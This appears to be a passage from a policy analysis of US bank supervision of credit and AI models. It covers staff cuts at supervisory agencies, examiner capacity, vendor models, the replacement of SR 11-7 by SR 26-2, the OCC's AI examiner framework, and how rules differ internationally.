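Those who want supervision to have a narrower focus cite Silicon Valley Bank as evidence. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that much of supervision resembled management consulting and that examiners should focus on core financial risks. Kupiec (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that none of the supervisors' communications addressed the bank's actual liquidity risk or the financial consequences of its interest rate risk.

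Kupiec's claim is a little too strong, because the six liquidity findings of November 2021 covered stress tests and the grouping of deposits, and the MRA of November 2022 covered the interest rate model. But the list of 31 open findings mostly supports him. About 15 concerned technology, data security or outside suppliers, and one concerned interest rate risk. A bank with limited staff that has to answer 15 findings about matters such as passwords and software inventories has less time for the one that could cause it to fail. The bunq case adds the argument that supervisors sometimes mistake an unfamiliar process for a bad one.

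Opponents of the new rule can cite the same bank. The faults in how it managed interest rate risk looked like paperwork problems when examiners first saw them. The bank's policy did not specify which scenarios to run, nobody compared the model's forecasts with results, and limits went years without a review. The bank was profitable in 2020 and 2021, so an examiner would have struggled to show that material harm was likely. By late 2022 the harm was easy to show, but it was too late to repair. The reviewers had already identified a higher burden of proof as one reason for the delays, and the new rule makes a higher burden a regulatory requirement. Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders take a light-touch approach or cut its staff sharply.

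Examiners can still make observations about weak processes, but these seem a poor substitute for an MRA. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors communicated the interest rate faults through advisories and observations for about two years, and the bank did not correct them.

Whether the change is wise depends on whether examiners can tell in advance which weak processes will lead to losses. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors couldn't, and they postponed the examination that mattered most. That is a good reason to tell examiners to look at large financial risks first, but a much weaker reason to make them prove more before they write down what they find. The agencies could have done the first without the second. Requiring more proof is likely to do the most harm when examiners review models, because a missing validation or an unsupported assumption is a fault of process until the model goes wrong.

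## Limits on examiners: staff, skill, time and access to suppliers

An examiner needs more time to show that a weak process will probably cause material harm than to document the weakness. American agencies have raised the standard of proof while losing staff, so they will probably pursue fewer model faults unless each examiner gets more work done.

### How many models an agency can test

There are few public figures on how long an examination takes. In NOTUS's *Diminished But Still Alive*, a CFPB employee in California says they would normally have done eight or nine examinations in 17 months, or about one every two months. This is only a rough guide to how long it takes to examine a model, because examinations can overlap, several people usually share one, and the CFPB examines a whole product line or policy, of which a credit model may be a small part. The ECB's review of capital models,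 which went much deeper, completed 200 investigations in about five years with help from national supervisors.

The OCC had the equivalent of 3,090 full-time staff working on supervision in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. It supervised 961 banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, which works out to about three staff for each. Most of these staff are not model specialists, and the largest banks have resident teams, which leaves fewer people for the other institutions.

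Examiners mostly review a bank's own checks because testing every model themselves would take too long. Suppose an agency has 40 people who can rebuild and test a machine learning model, and each test takes one of them two months. Together they can test 240 models a year. If the ten largest banks have 300 high-tier models each, testing them all would take twelve and a half years. Reading a validation report takes perhaps two days, so 27 of the 40 could read all 3,000 reports in a year.

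Reading reports doesn't reveal whether the validators did good work, though. The agency could instead choose 20 high-tier models at random from each bank and repeat the validation. If a tenth of a bank's validation reports had missed a serious fault, the sample would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% had, the chance would be about a third. The 200 tests would occupy 33 specialists, and the other seven could read about a quarter of the reports. This seems a better use of specialists than reading everything, because a bank that knows examiners may repeat any validation has a reason to do all of them properly.

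Banks have grown much faster than the agencies that supervise them. Tarullo calculates that the five largest American bank holding companies had about $2.3 trillion of assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than a threefold increase after inflation. The number of OCC examiners rose by about 27% over the same period, and the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022, to roughly 3,700. He warns that the agencies do not count staff in a standard way. Mergers have left fewer banks to examine, and one $10 billion bank takes less work to examine than five $2 billion banks. But large banks now trade derivatives on a scale that few did in 1999, and he thinks this complexity matters more than size.

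### Where the staff cuts stand

| Agency | Before the cuts | Latest figure | Who the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 3,090 (fiscal year 2025) | 2,455 (estimate for fiscal year 2026) | Supervision staff |
| Federal Reserve | Nearly 500 authorised posts | About 350 (target for the end of 2026) | The supervision division in Washington |
| FDIC | Over 6,300 (end of 2024) | Just over 5,000 (January 2026) | All staff |
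| CFPB | 523 authorised posts (fiscal year 2025) | 350 in post (March 2026), of whom the agency wants to keep 77 | Supervision division |

The Federal Reserve's plan to shrink its supervision division became public in October 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) quoted a memo to staff. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, wanted to cut about 150 posts, leaving 350, mainly through retirements, attrition and voluntary departures. The Federal Reserve as a whole planned to shrink by only 10%, according to Banking Dive. Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) shows that the reduction falls on the division in Washington. Most examiners work for the twelve regional Reserve Banks, so the 150 posts are about 4% of the supervisory staff Tarullo counted in 2022.

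Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and Bowman's predecessor, argued that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to respond quickly and forcefully. The Washington division reviews the Reserve Banks' proposals to downgrade or penalise large banks, so having fewer reviewers could lengthen the queue, but it could also reduce the number of people who have to agree. There were delays even before the cuts. *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that staff in Washington and at the Reserve Banks had taken "several months" to update their records after banks fixed their faults.

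Bowman's reorganisation of the division was complete by June 2026, according to *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October the Federal Reserve announced that it would also regroup supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). It plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

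The best argument for a smaller Federal Reserve staff is that its examiners often duplicate other agencies' work. Under a memo described in American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*, they are to rely first on examinations by a bank's state or federal supervisor, and to do their own only if that is impossible. For national banks, that supervisor is the OCC. The plan would work much better if the OCC were growing, but it expected to lose a fifth of its supervision staff within a year.

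The OCC first planned to cut its staff to 2,571 across the whole agency in fiscal year 2026, and later raised the estimate to 2,767. The agency offered another round of buyouts in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026), so the eventual number may be lower. Lack of money doesn't explain the cuts. Fees from banks provide about 94% of the OCC's funding, Congress provides none, and the agency ended fiscal year 2025 with about $1.76 billion unspent. The OCC lists reducing regulatory burden first among its priorities.

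The OCC measures its efficiency by its costs per $100,000 of bank assets. The figure was $7.14 in 2025, and the target for 2027 is $6.22. The agency could reach that target by examining banks more efficiently or by examining them less, and the measure would be the same in either case.

The FDIC's staff shrank by about 20% in 2025, and its inspector general's office was concerned about keeping specialists, especially bank examiners, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

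The CFPB does less examining than its staff count suggests. An auditor in California had received no assignments in the 17 months since President Trump took office. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who also audits the CFPB, found that stop-work orders had temporarily halted supervision, while the attempted layoffs had little effect because courts blocked them. The bureau declined to meet with GAO staff, citing the litigation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026).

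The restructuring plan would keep 77 people in supervision, according to a chart in Mondaq's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*. The bureau's memo (Gradler 2026, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*) recommends carrying out the plan only if the courts lift an injunction against mass layoffs. In June an appeals court refused to let the administration go ahead immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). If the plan takes effect, the bureau would struggle to repeat the work it published in January 2025, when its teams built alternative credit models themselves, because that work needs data scientists and software engineers as well as examiners.

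### Skill, and the complaint about inexperienced examiners

GAO lists several ways agencies have tried to build expertise: training on how banks use AI, including generative AI; hiring knowledgeable staff; an FDIC working group that gathers data on banks' use of AI; and joint work among the four agencies that supervise banks and credit unions for soundness. The OCC also asked academics for papers on AI in banking and planned to invite the authors to present them to its staff. GAO reports no test of what examiners learned from these efforts.

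In a December 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors around the world, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise new technology in general. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues cite these figures in an article for S&P Global. Some of them belong to a firm that runs a platform for supervisory technology and may gain if supervisors buy more of it, but the supervisors had little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

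Pay is part of the problem, because someone who can find a flaw in a bank's machine learning model can usually earn much more at the bank or at a consultancy. Tarullo thinks the agencies have some outstanding supervisors, but that the average supervisor assigned to a large bank probably can't detect hidden risks that the rules fail to contain. The FDIC's review of Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, blamed vacancies on the supervisory team and a lack of experience suited to such a fast-changing bank.

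Three private-sector organisations told GAO that examiners without experience of AI might impose needless burdens on banks, such as unwarranted examinations or findings. This is plausible, since an inexperienced examiner might demand the weight of each variable in a tree model, which has no such weights, or insist on a full validation of software that sorts the post. But the same examiner might accept a chart of Shapley values as proof that refusal letters are accurate, or fail to notice that loans in the "out-of-time" test sample were also in the training data. Banks have reason to complain only about the errors that burden them, so their complaints show only part of the effect of inexperience.

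Career incentives, as well as inexperience, can lead examiners to issue needless findings. Tarullo describes how an agency's priorities turn into a checklist. Examiners protect their careers by working through it, and they may issue an MRA over a minor fault to show that they have covered an item, or press every bank to adopt the same "best practice". Expert examiners have the same incentive, so training would remove only some of the burden. Agency leaders would have to shorten the checklist to remove the rest.

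Buyouts could worsen the skills problem because people with good offers elsewhere are the most likely to accept them. If a team of ten examiners loses the only two who understand machine learning, it shrinks by 20% but can no longer test machine learning models.

After the 2007–09 crisis, the Federal Reserve pooled its experts to supervise the eight American banking groups it considers important to global financial stability. A central committee includes senior supervisors from Washington and the Reserve Banks, economists and market specialists, and five smaller committees coordinate the daily work. Supervisors can discuss doubts informally before raising them with a bank. Tarullo thinks supervisors find new risks better under this arrangement than they do at other banks, although some participants told him it had become rigid. Extending it to thousands of banks would take far more experts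 than the agencies have.

In the meantime, examiners mainly ask questions. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a 2026 Reuters story in The Daily Record, cites three unnamed people familiar with the discussions and reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask who can shut a system down, and one source said that AI comes up in every examination. A generalist can easily ask these questions, but checking the answers takes more skill. For example, a bank can truthfully report that its lending model can be turned off, even if it has never tried to process a day's applications without the model.

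### Models that a bank buys

Small institutions seldom build their own AI. Credit unions use suppliers' models in core parts of their business, according to officials at the NCUA, their supervisor. A supplier may refuse to show its code or training data because competitors could copy them, but the bank is still responsible for decisions it makes with the model. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, advised banks without full access to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models.

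A bank can learn a good deal without the code. Suppose a supplier sells the two-variable car loan scorecard as a sealed service, which takes an applicant's details and returns only a probability of default, $p$. The bank sends four invented applicants:

| Missed payments | Share of card limit used | Estimate returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.80% | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 3.92% | −3.2 |
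| 0 | 100% | 7.59% | −2.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 15.4% | −1.7 |

The bank can work out the whole formula from the first three rows: a constant of −4.0, a weight of 0.8 on a missed payment and a weight of 1.5 on card use. The fourth row checks whether the model simply adds the two effects. If it does, the last column should be −4.0 + 0.8 + 1.5 = −1.7, and it is. If the supplier had returned 25%, the bank would know that the two variables interact.

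Nobody could reconstruct a model with a thousand variables this way, since testing every pair once would take about half a million queries. The bank can still run several other tests:

- It can send the supplier its own past applications and compare the estimates with what happened. It should use only loans made after the supplier's training data ends, so it needs that date from the supplier, ideally in the contract.
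- It can fit a simple model for comparison, measure approval rates by group and check the reasons in refusal letters, much as it would for a model of its own. These tests need only its own records and the supplier's estimates.
- It can keep 500 fixed test applicants and send them every month. If any estimate changes, the supplier has altered the model. An update that affects only 1% of applicants would escape all 500 less than once in a hundred times.

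None of these tests shows where the training data came from, or how the model will treat customers unlike any the bank has had. They also need enough loans to detect a bad model. If a credit union makes 300 car loans and the model correctly predicts a 2% default rate, there would be about 6 defaults on average, and usually between 2 and 11. If the true rate were 4%, there would still be 11 or fewer defaults nearly half the time.

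The supplier can see much more. If 200 credit unions of that size use the model, they should have about 1,200 defaults between them. A 10% rise, to 1,320, would then be more than three standard errors above the expected number, if defaults were independent. This is a strong reason to let a supervisor examine suppliers directly. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC can examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The NCUA has no such power over credit unions' suppliers.

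GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving the NCUA authority to examine credit unions' suppliers, and repeated the recommendation in 2025 because Congress had not acted. The NCUA's chairman replied that this authority carried its own risks, including fewer or worse services for credit unions. GAO was not persuaded. A small supplier might drop its credit union customers to avoid an examination, but many suppliers still serve banks even though they already face examination, which suggests that the risk is modest.

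The NCUA could recover part of the lost information without a new law. It supervises the credit unions that use the model, so it could ask all 200 for their estimates and defaults and combine them. That would show whether the model works. Finding out why it fails, or whether the supplier knew, would require seeing the supplier's records.

Access is harder to get when a supplier relies on subcontractors. A credit union's loan software may use a scoring company, which may use another company's AI model to read payslips. A bank is unlikely to have tested subcontractors it can't name. Examiners have begun asking banks how they check subcontractors and whether they could leave a supplier after a security breach.

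### The supervisors' own models

Supervisors also rely on models, and have had trouble checking them. In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital large banks would have left after a severe recession, and the results help set their capital requirements. A 2016 GAO audit found that the Federal Reserve had not focused its management of model risk on the system of models that produces each bank's result.

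The gap matters because errors in separate models can add up. Suppose ten models each estimate the losses on one type of loan, and each has a standard error, $s$, of $2 billion. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the total is

$$s\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

where $n$ is the number of models. With independent errors the total has a standard error of about $6 billion. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all ten models react too weakly to unemployment, it is about $15 billion. Validators could approve each model separately without learning which of the two was true. American supervisors had themselves told banks in 2011 to consider their models together.

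Tarullo reports that the Federal Reserve has since released its stress test scenarios and model for public comment, citing changes in administrative law. Outsiders can now look for errors, a form of effective challenge that few supervisors accept. But banks can also look for loans whose risk the model underestimates, and make more of them.

As of December 2024, American supervisors used AI mostly to search and flag information. The Federal Reserve used a tool to search a bank's examination documents, which typically numbered from 100 to more than 1,000 and which examiners had previously read through by hand. The NCUA predicted the figures in credit unions' quarterly reports and asked about those outside the expected range. Officials told GAO that no agency used generative AI for supervision or let AI make decisions on its own.

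Supervisors elsewhere have also been slow to adopt AI. In the survey of 148, 2% described sustained use of generative AI, while 30% of financial institutions in a separate survey reported that they had fully deployed it. Fernández and colleagues attribute the gap to poor data, scarce skills, old computer systems and the need to defend decisions legally. At one central bank, an AI agent that helps analyse the risks of supervised firms cut a review from a week to less than a day and raised issues that staff might have missed. The article doesn't report how many false alarms the agent raised or how many risks it missed, which the central bank would expect a bank to know about a transaction monitoring model.

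### Could AI make up for missing examiners?

Tarullo concludes that incremental reforms won't fix supervision and that the agencies can't hire enough experts, so he considers AI the most promising solution. He proposes that an agency build its own AI model and feed it banks' financial data, their communications and confidential supervisory records. The model would flag possible weaknesses at each bank. An examiner would have to investigate each flag and record their conclusion, and the agency would record whether the examiner's superiors agreed. At first the flags would only supplement the ordinary examination programme.

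The proposal addresses examiners' incentives as well as their numbers. An examiner who raises an unfashionable concern risks being rebuffed by superiors. Career worries would not affect what software reports, and a written record would make it harder for a superior to drop the concern. Tarullo calls the benefits speculative and suggests trial runs first.

The workload looks manageable, at least on invented figures. Suppose the model checks 1,000 banks for 50 kinds of weakness each, and 200 of these 50,000 checks concern a real problem. If it catches 80% of the problems and wrongly flags 2% of the other checks, examiners receive 1,156 flags, of which 160 are real. If each flag takes one examiner a week, that is a year's work for about 25 people, whom the OCC could spare even after its cuts. If the model wrongly flags 10%, there are 5,140 flags, about 3% of them real, and the work takes about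 112 people. Examiners who find nothing behind 97 flags out of 100 will soon stop looking hard, as investigators of money laundering alerts know well.

Measuring those error rates would be difficult. Few banks fail, so the agency would have to judge the model mostly against past supervisory findings, which record only what examiners noticed. A model trained on those findings would learn to flag missing documents and outdated policies very well, but could miss what examiners missed. The agency could run the model on old files, such as those from 2021, and see whether it flags the banks that failed in 2023. The test would be invalid for a language model whose training text includes news of the failures. The agency would need a model trained only on text from before the failures, because disguising the banks' names might not be enough.

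The harder problem is getting supervisors to act on a flag. A model that Federal Reserve staff already used had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, and Tarullo found no sign in the public record that anyone followed it up. Requiring officials to document their reasons might have prompted a follow-up, since they would know that an inspector general could read those reasons later. The requirement would do much less under leaders who openly prefer lighter supervision, because they could record a refusal without embarrassment. The narrower rule on matters requiring attention (MRAs) would also let a bank ignore many correct flags until someone could link them to material harm.

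AI may be more useful for repeating the bank's tests, which is the slow part of examining a model. An examiner can verify this work, because a back-test on a given set of loans has a right answer. If AI tools cut the time for an in-depth test from two months to one week, the invented agency's 40 specialists could test about 1,840 models a year instead of 240, and would finish all 3,000 high-tier models in about 20 months. They would still have to obtain the loan data from each bank and keep it secure. Data privacy and security is already the top AI risk that supervisors and banks share in Fernández and colleagues' research.

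## What supervisors changed in their rules, and where countries differ

When American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 in April 2026, they told banks that the new text reflects fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. That statement is the closest American supervisors have come to publicly judging their own examinations of models. They gave no figures to support it, either on the faults examiners had found under the old guidance or on what following it had cost banks. Supervisors in Britain, the euro area, Canada and Singapore watched banks adopt similar models over the same years, but they have been asking more of banks while the American agencies now ask less.

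### SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 compared

| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates |
| Size of bank | No figure in 2011; the FDIC added $1 billion of assets in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion of assets |
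| Materiality | One consideration in deciding how much checking a model needs | The main consideration |
| Who validates | Generally people who did not develop the model, don't use it and have no stake in the result | People independent enough to be objective, wherever they sit in the bank |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example because data are scarce | Also when, for example, the business need is urgent |
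| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The agencies added the word "complex" to the definition of a model without explaining it. The car loan scorecard was clearly a model in 2011, but a bank could now argue that the scorecard's two-variable formula is too simple to count, no matter how much lending depends on it. The agencies also exclude rule-based software, but only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins its design or use. TD Bank's staff tuned some of their alert thresholds statistically, so two people at the same bank could reasonably disagree about whether those alert rules are models.

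The $30 billion threshold has an exception for smaller banks with many or complex models, or with business outside traditional community banking. The exception seems to cover the right kind of bank. Community Federal, for example, has less than $1 billion of assets, but its triage software closed alerts that investigators should have seen, and it provides dollar accounts for a money transfer company, which is not traditional community banking. The threshold makes sense for preventing large bank failures but less sense for protecting customers, because a faulty scorecard harms the applicants it refuses just as much at a bank with $20 billion of assets as at one with $40 billion.

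In 2011 the agencies described arrangements that help validators stay independent, including separate reporting lines and pay tied to the quality of their validation work. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies kept "sufficient independence" as a condition of effective challenge, and said the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

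Rigour is in principle a better test of a validation than reporting lines, since a validator can report to the right person and still do poor work. But a generalist can check a reporting line in a few minutes, while judging rigour means redoing part of the validation. At U.S. Bank, the manager of the monitoring system wrote its validation reports himself, and the OCC could object to that without checking any mathematics. The agencies have moved towards judging rigour, which needs specialists, while they are losing staff.

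In 2011 a bank could use a model before validation if validating it first was not feasible. Now business urgency can be enough, and a department that wants to launch a product nearly always thinks the launch is urgent. The agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated, and limits can greatly reduce losses. Suppose a card approval model has a hidden fault that costs $100 per applicant, the bank receives a million applications a year, and validation takes four months. The fault would cost about $1.7 million before validators found it if the bank capped the model at 5% of applications, and about $13 million if the cap were 40%.

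The agencies also cut much of the detail from their guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists subjects that the agencies no longer discuss at length, including overrides, early warning measures and checks on computer code. Overrides were among the weak points in the ECB's review of capital models. Good banks will still do this work, but examiners now have less written guidance to point to when a bank doesn't.

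The OCC went further than the other agencies by also rescinding its 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and its 2021 handbook on model risk, which listed what examiners should ask for and in what order.

### The sentence about supervisory criticism

In SR 26-2, the agencies promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Bankers and their critics have argued about this sentence more than any other in the guidance. In a footnote, the agencies keep their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

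The agencies' regulations on the role of guidance, which the same footnote cites, have contained this principle since 2021. So for the last five years of SR 11-7, examiners were already not supposed to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) just because a bank had departed from that guidance. They had to explain why the departure was unsafe.

In practice the guidance helped her do that. If a bank had never validated the model behind a $3 billion mortgage portfolio, she could point to a published account of sound practice and ask why the bank had not followed it. She can still do so with SR 26-2, since the agencies continue to describe validation before first use as the general practice. The rule that the OCC and the FDIC adopted in August 2026 probably matters more than the sentence in SR 26-2, because she now also has to connect the missing validation to material financial harm or a breach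 of law.

### Why the agencies left out generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning, such as the tree models that banks use to approve card applications. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions such as making payments with limited human involvement. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank should use its own risk management to determine the controls on any tool outside the guidance.

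Bowman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, gave a second reason: supervisors had over time applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She expects other risk management practices to support the adoption of these tools.

One argument for the exclusion is practical. A validator who follows the 2011 text has to review the choice of variables and the data used to build the model. When a bank rents a language model from an AI developer, nobody has chosen the variables one by one, and the bank never sees the training data. British firms at the Bank of England roundtables in late 2025 thought the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was no longer workable for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more weight on testing whole systems, monitoring them and limiting what they can do.

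This is a good reason to write different tests for generative AI, but a weaker reason to leave out the general principles, because a bank can still write down what the tool is for, have someone independent test it, and compare its output with what later happened. Sharma (2026) made a similar case in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, two months before the agencies acted. Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, one of the banks that SR 11-7 was supposedly burdening, argued for refining the guidance with more continuous monitoring and clearer expectations on explainability, and warned that abandoning it risked leaving a regulatory vacuum.

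The exclusion also produces odd results. Suppose a bank has two tools that read car loan applications. One is a tree model with 50 inputs that estimates the probability of default. The other is a language model that reads the same applications and grades each applicant from 1 to 10. SR 26-2 covers the tree model but not the language model, which is harder to validate and may give the same applicant a different grade if the bank runs it again.

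Stanley (2026) pointed out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have legal duties for the second tool. For example, they must give accurate reasons for a refusal whatever technology they use. But another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers have to sort out most of the rest themselves. In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". It was still only planned in July, according to CRA's consultancy note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

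### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when it announced an examiner framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to ordinary AI, including chatbots that answer questions about overdraft fees. An executive order that autumn adopted "Super Intelligence" (SI) as the US administration's term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence, and the OCC defines it as those technologies together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

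The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its most useful suggestion is that a bank rank its tools by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them, and how closely people oversee them, rather than by their technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

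This is hard to reconcile with SR 26-2, in which the same agency excludes most rule-based software from the definition of a model and treats complexity as a source of risk. The November approach seems better because it would have caught the overdraft chatbot, which ranks at the bottom by financial loss, and would make a bank look at what a fixed rule is allowed to do.

The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, someone watches the system and can stop it. Suppose an agent refunds 3,000 disputed card fees a day, at $35 each. Approving every refund takes two minutes, or 100 hours a day in total, which is work for about 13 people. One person watching might take two hours to notice that the agent has started refunding fees wrongly. By then it would have made about 250 bad refunds, costing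 the bank $8,750, so the bank should clearly choose the watcher. If the same agent sent business payments of $50,000 at the same rate, two hours of errors would come to $12.5 million, and paying 13 people to approve the payments would be worth it.

For testing, the OCC borrows some of model risk management. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to how quickly a tool changes, how much its answers vary, and how far it relies on an outside supplier. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, which matters because an agent can perform very well on average and still occasionally fail badly.

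The OCC's framework is optional. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In effect, the framework gives examiners good questions to ask, but an examiner who gets a bad answer needs some other authority to act on it. The OCC intends to update this first version regularly, so the more interesting evidence will be what changes after examiners have used it for a year.

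State supervisors oversee about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Banks below the $30 billion threshold may therefore hear more about AI from state supervisors than from federal ones.

### Britain, the euro area, Canada and Singapore

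| | Date | Legal force | Scope | Machine learning | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Covered, except generative and agentic AI | New this year |
| UK: SS1/23 | Published May 2023, in effect May 2024 | Supervisory expectations, not rules | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital; all their models | Covered, with no separate regime | PRA planned to build on it |
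| Euro area: ECB guide to internal models | Machine learning chapter added July 2025 | Not binding, but banks need the ECB's permission for these models | Capital models only | Own chapter | Revised; ECB stressed that it is not binding |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Published September 2025, in effect May 2027 | Supervisory expectations, not law | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Part of the definition of a model | Preparation year |
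| Singapore: proposed guidelines on AI risk | Proposed November 2025 | Once final, guidelines rather than law | All financial institutions | Covers AI generally, including generative AI and agents | Comment period closed in January |

None of these texts is binding law, so the label "guidance" does little to explain how they differ. The ECB's guide has the most force because a bank that ignores it risks losing permission to use its model, or getting a limitation that raises its capital requirement, so the guide's legal status matters little to the ECB. By contrast, a bank doesn't need the American agencies' permission to use a card approval model.

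British supervisors rely more on personal responsibility. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which sets out its model risk principles, asks each bank to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, so the PRA knows whom to ask if nobody has validated a model. The PRA also expects a report to the bank's audit committee on how well the bank manages the models it uses for financial reporting.

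The PRA also explained that it wrote new expectations because it had found poor model risk management when reviewing banks' applications to use capital models and their accounting for expected loan losses, according to *New model risk management rules inc. simpler regime firms*, from Britain's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors. Similarly, the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how selected banks managed AI models in 2024, published its observations that December, and proposed guidelines eleven months later. In both countries, outsiders can see at least roughly how findings led to rules, which they can't do for SR 26-2.

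The British text also has a large gap. The PRA consulted on principles for all banks, but its *PS6/23* limited the final version to banks with permission to use their own capital models. A British lender that takes its risk weights from the standard tables is outside SS1/23, even if it uses machine learning for every lending decision. The American threshold depends on size and the British one on permission, and neither depends on how much a bank relies on models. Canada's guideline avoids this problem by covering every federally regulated institution. Each is expected to apply it in proportion to its risks, which leaves small institutions with more to interpret.

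Countries differ on whether their model rules cover the language model that grades car loan applicants. The US model guidance does not cover it. The PRA's rules in Britain probably would if the bank has a capital model permission, because their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs. The ECB's guide would cover it only if the bank used the grades to calculate capital. Canada's rules will cover it from May 2027, and Singapore's proposal would also cover it. Firms told the Bank of England that such differences raise their costs and keep them from using a tool across borders.

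In 2026, British supervisors were still deciding what to add to their rules. Breeden and Woods (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governors for financial stability and prudential regulation, told ministers in April that they intended to build on SS1/23 that year, using good practice they had seen at banks. They were also keeping their technology-neutral approach under review. The FCA has written no new AI rules, but in October its *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples from its supervision and testing programmes. Several firms at the Bank of England's roundtables had asked for published examples, which offer guidance without a checklist.

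International work might narrow the differences. The Bank of England's governor chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Bowman chairs one of its committees and said in the spring that it would consult on sound practices for AI in the third quarter of 2026. Any agreement will have to suit several countries whose model guidance covers generative AI and one whose guidance does not.

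### Had the old guidance become a checklist?

Banks argued that examiners treated SR 11-7 as law and worked through it item by item. The best evidence for this is a 2025 OCC notice telling community banks that the guidance did not require annual model validation, and that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated if the frequency suited its risks. The notice corrected earlier misreadings, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

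The 2011 text supports the OCC's reading. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for a review at least once a year, but the review could just confirm that earlier validation still held. They recommended a full validation only at some fixed interval. A community bank with 40 models that spends 240 hours a year validating each one needs 9,600 hours, or more than five full-time staff. If it spends a day reviewing each, it needs 320 hours. Examiners, consultants or the banks' own compliance staff had turned the annual review into an annual full validation.

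The text invited some of this. The agencies wrote that all banks "should ensure" their policies were consistent with its "supervisory expectations", and "should" appears in almost every paragraph. SR 26-2 almost never uses the word and mostly describes what sound practice involves. Tarullo, who does not favor light supervision, makes the same complaint about checklists.

There is much less evidence that examiners enforced the guidance harshly. The OCC issued only 17 MRAs related to AI in more than five years. That count misses some pressure, because a bank may follow an examiner's suggestion to avoid an argument. But even if SR 11-7 was in effect a law, the OCC rarely cited banks for breaking it in their use of AI.

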